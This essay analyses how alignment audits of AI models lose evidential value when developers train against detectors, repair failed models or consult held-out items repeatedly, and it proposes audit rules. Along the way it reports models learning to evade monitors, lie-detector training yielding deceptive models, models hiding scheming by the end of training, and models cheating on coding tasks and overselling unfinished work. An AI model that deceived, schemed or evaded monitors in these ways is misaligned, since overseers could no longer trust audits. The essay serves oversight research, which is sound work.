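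Out of 1,000 models made this way, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, five times the base rate.

If the developer penalises the model during training for failing the test, the model may learn to misbehave undetected. MacDermott's example assumes a test that is easy to get around, so misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

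Both results follow from Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Let $A$ mean that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)}\;=\;\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example, the odds of alignment start at 1 to 9. If the developer only discards models that fail, the ratio is $0.9/0.1=9$ and the odds become even. If the developer trains against the test, the ratio falls to about 1 and the odds stay at about 1 to 9.

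A developer who discards failures is using the test for *selection*, only to choose which models to keep. Training against the test is *optimisation*, because the test then influences how the models are made. With pure selection, the developer needs 5.6 candidates on average to get a pass, but a pass on the tenth attempt means the same as a pass on the first because every candidate is a separate draw from the same list.

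The table gives the chance that a passing model is aligned for other values. (These figures, and the further calculations below, are illustrations and not published results.)

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio 2 | Likelihood ratio 9 | Likelihood ratio 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 48% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |

Nobody appears to have measured either number for a real series of candidates, and opinions on the base rate differ widely. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* holds that current language models are genuinely helpful and honest in most contexts, with exceptions such as cheating on coding tasks and overselling unfinished work. It contrasts this with Nate Soares's expectation that the first artificial minds will by default be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clear goal that anyone could direct.

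If the optimists are right that most models are aligned, a developer may discard good models. If 90% of models were aligned, half of those that failed MacDermott's test would be aligned.

The likelihood ratio is also poorly known. Catching three saboteurs out of three establishes only that an audit catches at least 37% of misaligned models. If it caught only 37%, a pass would raise the probability that a model is aligned from a base rate of 10% to just 14%.

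### More attempts, more chances of a false pass

In MacDermott's example, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned however many attempts the developer makes, but the chance of releasing a misaligned model grows with the number of attempts. A developer who makes one attempt, and releases the model only if it passes, has a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned one. With up to five attempts the chance is 31%, and with up to twenty it is 49%. The chance of releasing an aligned model grows at the same rate, so whether to keep trying depends on how bad a misaligned release would be compared with releasing nothing.

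The worst case is a developer whose methods never produce an aligned model. Each candidate still has a 10% chance of passing, so the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

A pass after several failures is false if the model is still misaligned, even if every measured flag rate is accurate. If the test missed only 1% of misaligned models, 20 independent attempts with such models would still produce at least one false pass 18% of the time.

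These figures assume that each candidate passes or fails independently of the others. Twenty near-copies of one model would mostly pass or fail together, so the chance of at least one pass would be closer to 10% than to 88%. Varying the candidates more gives the developer more chances to find an aligned model, but also more chances to find a misaligned one that the detector misses.

### When the candidates share causes

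The ideas on MacDermott's list succeed or fail independently. Real candidates usually come from one team and share a pretrained model, most of their training data and the team's beliefs about what makes a model safe. If those beliefs are wrong, they are wrong for every candidate, so a run of failures is also evidence about the next one.

Suppose the developer doesn't know whether the team's approach is fairly good, producing aligned models 19% of the time, or nearly hopeless, producing them 1% of the time. Both are equally likely at the start, so the average base rate is still 10%. The test is the same as before.

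If the first candidate passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned, as in the original example. If it fails, the nearly hopeless approach becomes more likely than the fairly good one. A candidate fails with probability 74.8% under the fairly good approach and 89.2% under the nearly hopeless one, so after $m$ failures the odds in favour of the fairly good approach fall from even to $(0.748/0.892)^m$.

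| Failures before the first pass | Probability, before the pass, that the approach is fairly good | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 46% | 48% |
| 3 | 37% | 43% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% |
| 9 | 17% | 28% |
| 20 | 3% | 12% |

After nine failures, a model that passes has only about a 28% chance of being aligned. The developer's estimate of the base rate fell from 10% to about 4% before the tenth candidate arrived. The detector still works as well as it did on its first use, and nobody has trained against it. Anyone who sees the pass without a record of the nine failures would put the chance at 50%.

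The calculation treats each failure as an independent trial of the approach. If the nine candidates were small variations on one model, their failures would be much weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, perhaps little stronger than a single failure. Nine failures from quite different training runs would be stronger evidence that something the runs have in common is at fault.

A run of failures can also be evidence that the test is strict, which makes a later pass more convincing. Suppose the developer knows that 10% of candidates are aligned but doesn't know whether the test passes 1% or 19% of misaligned models, and considers the two equally likely. A pass on the first attempt again gives a 50% chance that the model is aligned. After nine failures, the test is much more likely to be the stricter one, because the stricter test fails candidates more often, and a pass then gives about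 a 74% chance.

The same nine failures therefore lower confidence in the passing model in one case and raise it in the other. A developer who tells a regulator "our audit is tough, it rejected nine candidates" is assuming the second case. The auditor can't tell from the verdicts alone which case applies, because a poor training method and a strict test both produce failures. The auditor needs separate evidence about how the detector performs on models known to be aligned or misaligned.

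### Repairing a failed model

After a failure, most developers would try to work out what went wrong and change the training accordingly, rather than pick a new idea at random. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that the chance of getting an aligned model on the next attempt depends on how far back the developer rolls the training and how much the evaluation revealed about the cause.

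A repair starts with a model that is almost certainly misaligned. In MacDermott's example, a model that fails has a 98.8% chance of being misaligned. The repair may remove the misalignment, or it may remove only what the detector responds to, which leaves the model misaligned but more likely to pass.

Suppose that, after several rounds of repair, misaligned models pass half the time instead of a tenth of the time, and 10% of candidates are still aligned. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 1.8, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to about 17%. The developer would also get a pass sooner, after 1.9 candidates on average instead of 5.6, and might conclude from this that the repairs were working.

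In this example, 54% of repaired candidates pass. The original test would also pass 54% of candidates if the repairs had raised the share of aligned candidates to 55% and left the detector as reliable as before. In that case, a passing model would have a 92% chance of being aligned. The developer sees the same pass rate either way, so they can't tell from a rising pass rate whether more models are aligned or the misaligned ones are just harder to detect.

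Repair can still be the better policy. Even if it lets half of all misaligned models through, it matches the 50% from restarting as long as it cures the problem in about 36% of cases. A developer who has found a definite cause, such as a faulty reward that encouraged cheating, could reasonably hope for a higher cure rate, but one who keeps adjusting the data until the flag rate falls has less reason to.

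Some repairs seem more likely than others to address the cause. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests that an AI judge that detects misbehaviour should describe it at several levels of generality, so that the developer can derive principles from the description and train the model on them. It also lists correcting the flaw in the training environment that made cheating possible, or leaving the affected samples out of training. The essay predicts that training on principles would produce less hidden misbehaviour than a direct penalty, but presents this as a judgement, not an experimental result.

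The quality of the detector also matters. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that developers who can detect misalignment can study ways of removing it by iterating, or even training, against their detectors, and that this is more useful when the detectors are more robust. In the odds formula, a robust detector is one whose likelihood ratio stays high while developers iterate or train against it.

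### Can training on a detector be worth the cost?

One reply to MacDermott is that a developer should care about the whole product in the odds formula and not only about the likelihood ratio. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the behaviour people want, such as a detector's score. Training on a proxy usually makes it less informative as a test, but may also make more of the models aligned. Write $L_1$ and $o_1$ for the likelihood ratio and the starting odds when the developer trains on the proxy, and $L_2$ and $o_2$ when the developer holds it back. Training on it gives better passing models if

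$$L_1\,o_1\;>\;L_2\,o_2.$$

In MacDermott's example, $L_2=9$ and $o_2=1/9$, so the product is 1. If training on the test reduced the likelihood ratio to 1.5 but raised the base rate to 50%, the product would be 1.5 and a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned. If the test no longer distinguished aligned from misaligned models, a base rate of 50% would keep the product at 1.

MacDermott's 10% therefore depends on assuming that training against the test does not improve models. This may be too pessimistic for a signal that shapes a model early, before bad behaviour is entrenched or the model can pass dishonestly. Training on the wrong signal can also do more harm than his example allows. A developer who rewards models for admitting few mistakes may favour dishonest models over honest ones. That would lower the base rate and push the likelihood ratio below 1, so a pass would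 count as evidence against the model.

The number of models a developer can afford to discard also matters. With MacDermott's figures, holding the test back takes 5.6 full training runs on average. A company that can pay for only one run, and will release the result whatever the test finds, benefits only from a higher base rate. It may as well use the test's signal in training if doing so makes models safer.

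*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by the research organisation FAR in which training with a lie detector produced either mostly honest or mostly deceptive models, depending on the detector and how the model was trained. The researchers used a detector that reads activations to help choose which answers to reward, in a setting where human raters preferred deception that went undetected. With one training method, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and less than 25% of the time when it caught more than about 80%. Keeping the model close to its honest starting point, or using another training method, also led to mostly honest models.

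These figures are shares of dishonest answers, so they can't be put into the formula as base rates of aligned models. They suggest, though, that a moderate improvement in a detector can determine whether training on it helps or harms. The researchers could tell which had happened because they had labels showing which answers were true. A developer looking for a hidden problem usually has no such labels, so a lower score on the detector used in training could mean either outcome. To find out whether the base rate has risen, the developer needs a measure that wasn't used in training.

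### Which signals should stay in reserve?

The dispute over training on interpretability methods is largely about which measures can play this role. In the objection quoted earlier, Yudkowsky concedes that optimising against a detector partly produces more aligned thoughts, but he worries that it also partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that developers should keep every interpretability method in reserve, training only on a model's final output and never on an analysis of its internal workings. He calls training on interpretability methods "the most forbidden technique" because it uses up the means of detecting misbehaviour.

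*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also cites John Wentworth, who objects to training on judgements of output as well, because this too rewards bad behaviour that looks good. If developers applied his position consistently, they would have very little to train on.

Bronson Schoen argues for reserving internal measures in particular because an auditor has nothing earlier to check if a developer trains on the activations and the warning signs disappear. If the developer trains only on behaviour, the auditor can still check the written reasoning and the activations that produced it. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful technique unless somebody has shown that it hides misbehaviour. He thinks the burden of proof should be on the companies to show first that a detector they kept out of training still works.

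Nanda replies that "interpretability" covers many methods, and that training on one of them needn't ruin the rest. If simple probes stop working, more complex ones may still work, and so may probes for other concepts. If the model is trained against a fixed probe, he thinks researchers could probably fit a new one afterwards and use it for evaluation. He worries more about retraining the probe regularly during training, for example every 100 steps, because this might produce a model that is hard to read with any probe. For a reserved audit, the developer therefore has to keep the probe secret and also avoid training methods that could defeat the whole family of probes it belongs to.

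Steven Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models. He argues in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) that straightforwardly training these models on interpretability signals is almost certainly a very bad idea. He thinks it could become acceptable if the tools improved enough to detect any problematic thought, but he considers that unlikely.

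Byrnes defends an exception for systems that learn beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. A reward based on an interpretability tool's reading of the beliefs would directly change only the desires, so training wouldn't directly push the beliefs to become unreadable. He later added that indirect pressure could still arise, and he describes the approach only as not obviously doomed. Language models don't have this separation, so his exception gives developers no reason to train current models on the detector in a reserved audit.

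### Do reserved probes keep working?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested some of these expectations on a small open model, Gemma-3-1B. They had it write five responses to each of a set of toxic online comments. They trained one copy of the model to prefer the response that a text classifier rated least toxic over the one it rated most toxic. They trained a second copy on pairs chosen the same way by a single probe, and a third on pairs chosen by the average score of ten probes.

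The researchers then checked two kinds of probe that had played no part in training. They fitted the *held-out* probes on separate data before training, and the *retrained* probes to the new model afterwards. The table gives each kind's AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic response above a random non-toxic one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Signal used in training | Toxic responses (23% before training) | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of retrained probes |
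|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training on probes reduced toxicity and left other probes able to detect what remained, as Nanda had thought likely for a fixed probe. More surprisingly, the probes lost the most accuracy when the researchers trained only on the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses by their probe scores favors preserving the features that probes detect, while choosing by text does not.

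Keeping a detector out of training may therefore not be enough to preserve its accuracy. In the odds formula, the likelihood ratio could be lower for the tenth candidate than for the first just because ordinary retraining changed how the model represents the problem. The auditor can't apply a detection rate measured on an early candidate to a much-changed later one.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added a penalty based on the probes' scores. The share of toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, so the penalty made little difference. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but retrained probes had an AUC of at least 0.957, about as high as after fine-tuning without the penalty. Wehner and Fritz conclude that training against a collection of probes has little practical benefit when researchers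 can fit new ones afterwards.

This evidence comes from a single run of each experiment on a very small model, and Wehner and Fritz warn that the results are noisy. They measured toxicity on only 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 15% could easily be chance. They could label responses and fit new probes to the trained model because toxicity is visible in the text. To do the same for concealed deception, an auditor would first need a reliable way to label the new model's answers.

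A developer with several detectors could use some in training and reserve others, but the benefit depends on whether the detectors miss the same models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model trained to insert flaws into code learned to get past either of two monitors alone, but its reasoning gave it no advantage against both together. That is a reason to train on several different signals at once, though doing so leaves fewer of them for the audit.

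How much a second reserved detector adds depends on how often it misses the same misaligned models as the first. Suppose 10% of candidates are aligned, and each detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. By the odds formula, a candidate that passes one detector has a 50% chance of being aligned. Passing both raises the chance to 90% if the detectors' errors are independent, but only to 64% if half of the misaligned models that get past the first also get past the second. If the second detector misses every misaligned model that the first one missed, a second pass adds nothing.

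## What rules keep a reserved audit usable?

The limits on consultations hold only if the auditor counts every consultation and developers learn nothing about the items in any other way. Organisers of machine-learning contests have tried to enforce similar conditions for more than a decade, but contestants have found ways round their rules. Some of the same weaknesses could affect a reserved audit.

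### Counting every submission

In 2015, the ImageNet challenge allowed each team two submissions a week to the server that held its test labels. According to the organisers' notice (ImageNet, 2015), a team from the Chinese company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, when the limit would have allowed about 48. More than 40 came within five days in March.

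The organisers said the team had two unfair advantages, because it could pick the best of many similar systems by test score and use the test data to decide which methods to develop next. A developer that retrains after a failed audit gains the second advantage too. The organisers told the team that its results weren't comparable with other people's and asked it to stay away for 12 months. Ren Wu, writing for the team, apologised for exceeding the limit. AIwire (2015) reported that Baidu then held an inquiry and dismissed him, though he denied breaking any rules.

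Limits of this kind are still common. A 2026 contest on the platform DrivenData allowed three submissions in any seven days (forum thread *Urgent*). When the contestant kirusha asked for more attempts in *Increase submissions limit*, DrivenData replied that organisers set the limit before the start, partly because of the risk of overfitting, and generally can't change it midway.

The Japanese platform SIGNATE counts a submission even if its evaluation ends in an error (*If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission*). An auditor should likewise count runs that crash, because whether a run crashes may depend on the reserved items, and a crash would then reveal something about them.

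### Keeping back the score that counts

Kaggle also limits submissions, but its final rankings depend on the private test sets described earlier. According to Packt's Kaggle handbook, each entrant chooses a few submissions, usually two, before a contest closes, and Kaggle reveals their private scores only afterwards.

Precise public scores can reveal the hidden test labels. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, Whitehill (2017) attacked a cancer-screening contest that reported log loss, a score based on the probability an entrant gives to each correct answer. An entrant can choose the probabilities for a few test examples so that every combination of true labels would produce a different score, and then work out the labels from the score. By repeating this on small batches, Whitehill reached a perfect log loss of zero and placed fourth out of 848 in the first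 stage.

ARC Prize, a contest based on visual puzzles, has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The live leaderboard used the *semi-private* set. The organisers scored entries on the *private* set only once, after the contest closed, and the rules in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize 2025* required teams to publish their solutions before they saw that score. The private set is protected by this single use rather than by its size, because with only 120 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees even a single score only to within about 11 points at 95% confidence.

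The semi-private set also serves to test commercial models, which means sending its tasks to other companies' servers. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC Prize Verified*, the current testing policy, requires those companies to agree not to retain the data. The foundation also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and compares scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap between them narrows, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. (A gap can also narrow because both scores are approaching 100%.)

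Measurements other than the score can also help. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner, an entrant in a 2026 contest with 50 public and 50 private neural networks, pointed out that one submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. He suspected that the submission treated the public networks differently.

ARC Prize tells companies not to expect to improve their models through repeated rounds of its feedback. A reserved audit can't use quite the same rule, because a developer whose model fails has to be able to repair it and have it audited again. The auditor therefore has to count these repeat audits.

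### Who can see the items

FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the organisation Epoch AI, shows why it matters who owns a test. OpenAI commissioned the original 300 problems and has access to their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI was to receive only the problem statements for the holdout. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about OpenAI's role. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that only a verbal agreement stopped OpenAI from training on the problems.

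Withholding only the answers would protect an interpretability audit much less than a test with separate answers, because an audit item has no separate solution. A developer who has the prompt can run a candidate model on it, read the activations and apply any detector to them.

Keeping the prompts secret is also harder than in an ordinary test. An outside tester can send questions to a model over the internet, but a detector needs the model's activations. The auditor must therefore either get the model's weights or run the items on the developer's machines, where somebody may log them. Running them there requires an environment that the auditor controls, with no network connection and no logs that the developer can read. When ARC Prize verifies an entry, its staff take similar precautions. They check the code for logging and unknown connections, then replace the public tasks with hidden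 ones and run the code themselves.

Hidden data can also leak without any submission, and a count of submissions would not record such a leak. VICE's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* describes how Kaggle disqualified the winner of a pet adoption contest for fraudulently obtaining test data. A faulty interface also exposed results from private leaderboards to ordinary users, according to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*.

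### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

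Even if several variants are equally good, the winner's curse inflates the highest score. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the difference. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, because choosing the best variant is a real improvement if the variants truly differ in quality. Arena regards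 that as a good use of its tests.

Arena also pointed out that the inflation disappears as visitors vote on the released model. Its April 2026 rules, published in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let companies test several variants and receive the results privately. If a company releases one of them, Arena marks that variant's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To get a score for a model before release, a company must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including permanent publication of every result and a limit such as three variants at a time.

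A fixed audit receives no new votes, but the auditor can get the same benefit by keeping a second batch of items to confirm a pass. Suppose 27 candidates all have a population flag rate of 12% and their flags are independent. The chance that at least one passes on 2,000 items is about 8%. That candidate would pass again on 2,000 fresh items only about 0.3% of the time. (This calculation and the others below are applications made here, and no developer is known to follow the rules that they support.)

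### A procedure for audits

These experiences suggest the following procedure:

1. Someone outside the training team holds the items, preferably at another organisation. Anyone who has read them stays out of decisions about training until the auditor retires them.
2. Before the first consultation, the auditor writes down the detector and its settings, the pass mark, the form of the report, the error allowance and the retirement rule, and deposits a dated copy with a third party.
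3. For each consultation, the developer registers the candidate before the run. The entry gives the date, the reason for the request, what has changed since the last candidate and a *hash* of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The auditor runs the audit once, sends only the agreed report and adds it to the log. Crashed and abandoned runs go in the log as well.
5. When the retirement rule applies, the auditor stops using the batch for verdicts and opens a new one.
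6. If the error allowance runs out and no new batch is ready, the auditor gives no further verdicts.

The audit should report only pass or fail if the developer expects several attempts, because longer reports use up the allowance much faster. The hash lets anyone check that the developer released the model that passed. Recording the reason for each request helps distinguish a real repair from a second try with almost the same model.

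The last rule will be the hardest to keep, because a company with a finished model and no consultations left will want one more. This is why the third party should hold a copy of the rules. The company could still release the model, but it shouldn't say the model passed the audit.

#### Replacing items

The simplest way to replace items is to collect far more than the first audit needs, divide them randomly into batches and seal the spare batches. An auditor with 8,000 items from the same source can make four batches of 2,000. Each retired batch can join the open set, where developers can study every item.

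Sealed items may become outdated as models and their uses change. An auditor who replaces them should run both the old and new batches on a model that is no longer being developed. With 2,000 items in each batch and a flag rate near 10%, chance alone would rarely make the two flag rates differ by more than 2 percentage points. A larger difference suggests that the new items are easier or harder than the old ones, and the auditor may need a different pass mark.

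Auditors also need a rule for faulty items. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI corrected in June 2026 and 12 that it removed, together 42% of the set. An auditor might find as many mistakes, and correcting them after seeing a candidate's results can bias the verdict. For example, a candidate with 220 flags on 2,000 items fails at 11%. If the auditor reviews only the flagged items and discards 24 as faulty, the candidate has 196 flags on 1,976 items and passes at 9.9%. Reviewers should therefore check all the items without knowing which ones the detector flagged, ideally before the first consultation.

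### Dividing the error allowance

The auditor usually won't know how many candidates to expect, but with a fixed tolerance of 5 points, this doesn't matter. In the running example, each possible candidate uses up $e^{-10}$, or 0.0045%, of probability. The auditor can add up these amounts after each consultation and retire the items before the total exceeds 5%.

A schedule is useful if the auditor wants a smaller margin for early candidates, or doesn't want to fix a last consultation. Let $\beta$ be the total error allowance, and give consultation $t$ the share

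$$\beta_t=\frac{\beta}{t(t+1)}.$$

The shares add up to no more than $\beta$ however long the series lasts, because $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}=\frac1t-\frac{1}{t+1}$ and the terms in between cancel. If $M_t$ different candidates could occupy position $t$, the margin for that consultation is

$$\tau_t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M_t/\beta_t)}{2n}}.$$

If the auditor retires the items at the first pass, $M_t=1$. If the auditor continues after passes and reports only pass or fail, $M_t=2^{t-1}$. The table uses 2,000 independent items and a total allowance of 5%.

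| Consultation | Share of the allowance | Margin if items retire at the first pass | Margin if the auditor continues after passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 0.17% | 4.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 10 | 0.045% | 4.4 points | 5.9 points |
| 20 | 0.012% | 4.8 points | 7.5 points |

Not knowing the number of consultations widens the margins only a little here. If the auditor knew there would be exactly ten, and retired the items at the first pass, equal shares would give every candidate a margin of 3.6 points. With the schedule, the tenth candidate has a margin of 4.4 points, and the thousandth would have a margin of only 6.5.

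The auditor can also use the schedule to set the pass mark. To be confident that no passing candidate has a population value above 15%, the auditor subtracts the margin from 15%. If the items retire at the first pass, the mark is 12.0% for the first candidate and 10.6% for the tenth. The mark can change from candidate to candidate because the auditor fixed the whole schedule before drawing any items.

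Each new batch of items adds another chance of a misleading result. If each of four batches is allowed a 5% chance, the chance of at least one misleading result could reach 20%. An auditor who wants to keep the chance at 5% for the whole programme can divide that 5% among the batches with the same formula. The first batch would get 2.5%, which lowers its limit at a fixed tolerance from 1,101 consultations to 550.

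### Testing one item at a time

A *sequential test* lets the auditor examine items one by one and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The auditor can build such a test from *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers calculated from the data. If the hypothesis being tested is true, an e-value's expected value is at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a candidate's population flag rate is at least 15%. The auditor starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by $0.10/0.15$ for every flagged item and by $0.90/0.85$ for every unflagged one. At a flag rate of exactly 15%, the average factor is

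$$0.15\times\frac{0.10}{0.15}+0.85\times\frac{0.90}{0.85}=1,$$

and at higher rates it is below 1. Ville's inequality, a standard result, then says that the chance of the product ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The auditor may check it after every item and pass the candidate once it gets there.

With $\alpha=0.5\%$, the product has to reach 200. A candidate with a 5% flag rate would take about 156 items on average to get there, and one with a 10% rate would take about 486. For a candidate with a 20% rate, the product would fall below 1/20 after about 85 items, and the auditor could then fail the candidate.

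Bad candidates need so few items that the auditor may be able to use new ones for each candidate. Nine candidates at 20% followed by one at 10% would use about 1,250 of the 2,000 items. Ten tests at 0.5% each use up exactly the 5% allowance, and the auditor can tell the developer everything about the items used so far, because no later candidate will be tested on them. If the auditor instead divided the items into equal sets beforehand and set a pass mark of 10%, the audit would support only four consultations with this guarantee.

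A candidate close to the threshold, such as one with a flag rate of 12%, might use up all the remaining items without a result. The auditor should therefore set a maximum number of items for each candidate and fail any that is still undecided when it reaches that limit. The guarantee is also weaker than in the running example, because it doesn't give a separate margin for each measured rate.

E-values don't make used items valid for another audit, because their expected value is at most 1 only if the candidate doesn't depend on the items. If a developer learned which of the 2,000 prompts had caused flags and trained the next candidate to avoid those flags, the product could reach about $10^{49}$ with no improvement on other prompts. For the same reason, an auditor can't multiply the results of successive candidates on the same items.

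An auditor who reuses items and reports only pass or fail can still run a sequential test under the same counting rules, by multiplying the required evidence by the number of possible transcripts. If the audit continues even after a pass, the tenth consultation requires 512 times as much evidence, because the nine earlier reports could have formed 2^9 different transcripts.

### Leaks that a count misses

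The log records formal consultations but not what people remember from reading the audit. An engineer who helped write the audit may later design training data with similar scenarios, without intending to train on the test. ARC Prize requires staff with a personal interest in a company to withdraw from decisions about testing it. An audit needs a similar rule for anyone who knows its items, and the rule must still apply after they change teams.

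Audit prompts can also reach the training data through ordinary logs. Chatbot Arena, for example, shares conversations with the companies whose models it tests. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training set from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this benchmark doesn't represent the live leaderboard because it is fixed and has an AI judge. But that objection gives little reassurance about an audit whose items are also fixed.

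#### Checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved during training. If somebody runs the reserved audit on one out of curiosity and tells the training team the result, that counts as a consultation, even if nobody intended to release the checkpoint.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, makes a good case for examining checkpoints. It argues that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and conceal them by the end, so it wants outside assessors to study intermediate checkpoints and the data used between them. It thinks that scheming, if it arises, would more likely than not be detectable during training but much harder to detect in the finished model.

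An auditor can test checkpoints with little loss if the results stay sealed until the items retire. Each checkpoint then adds one model to the count, but the developer learns nothing that could shape the next candidate. In the running example, if the audit ends at the first pass and each candidate has 30 sealed checkpoints, the limit falls from 1,101 consultations to 35.

An auditor who finds serious evidence of sabotage in a checkpoint can't reasonably keep quiet about it, so the rules should let the auditor raise an alarm, with whatever detail is necessary, and require them to retire the items immediately afterwards. Until the auditor raises an alarm, the lack of one is the same report every time, so it doesn't increase the number of possible transcripts.

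#### Successive generations

A developer may want to use the same audit for this year's model and next year's. The new model can depend on the old verdicts even if a different team trains it, because it may start from a model that passed or learn from that model's answers. ImageNet's organisers had the same concern about Baidu. They asked it not to submit anything new that built on the earlier results, even for other tasks, because those tasks shared some of the data.

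The count should therefore continue from one generation to the next. If the third candidate of the first generation passed, the first candidate of the second generation is the fourth consultation, and the generous limit for stopping at the first pass no longer applies. Using new audit items solves this part of the problem, but the developer also learns what the detector tends to flag. That knowledge carries over to every new batch of items, so at some point the auditor may need a new detector as well.

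### What developers disclose

To apply these limits to a system card from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, a reader would need to know how many candidates and checkpoints the auditor tested, how many failed, what the developer learned each time, and whether the audit items had been used on an earlier model. The reader needs this history because earlier failures can change what the released model's pass means.

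Anthropic's risk update for Claude Mythos Preview provides part of the necessary information by describing what the company keeps out of training. But knowing that a method was held back is not enough to determine how often anyone consulted it.

Apollo Research proposes a *process review*, in which developers would record what they noticed at each point in a training run and how they responded, for example by repairing a faulty reward or adding a data set. An outside reviewer would read the record, with some details removed if needed. Apollo Research thinks companies could share such logs more easily than their training data, but says that nobody yet knows how much repeated repair is acceptable. It also warns that developers have an incentive to understate how much repair they did, so a log kept only by the developer would be limited evidence.
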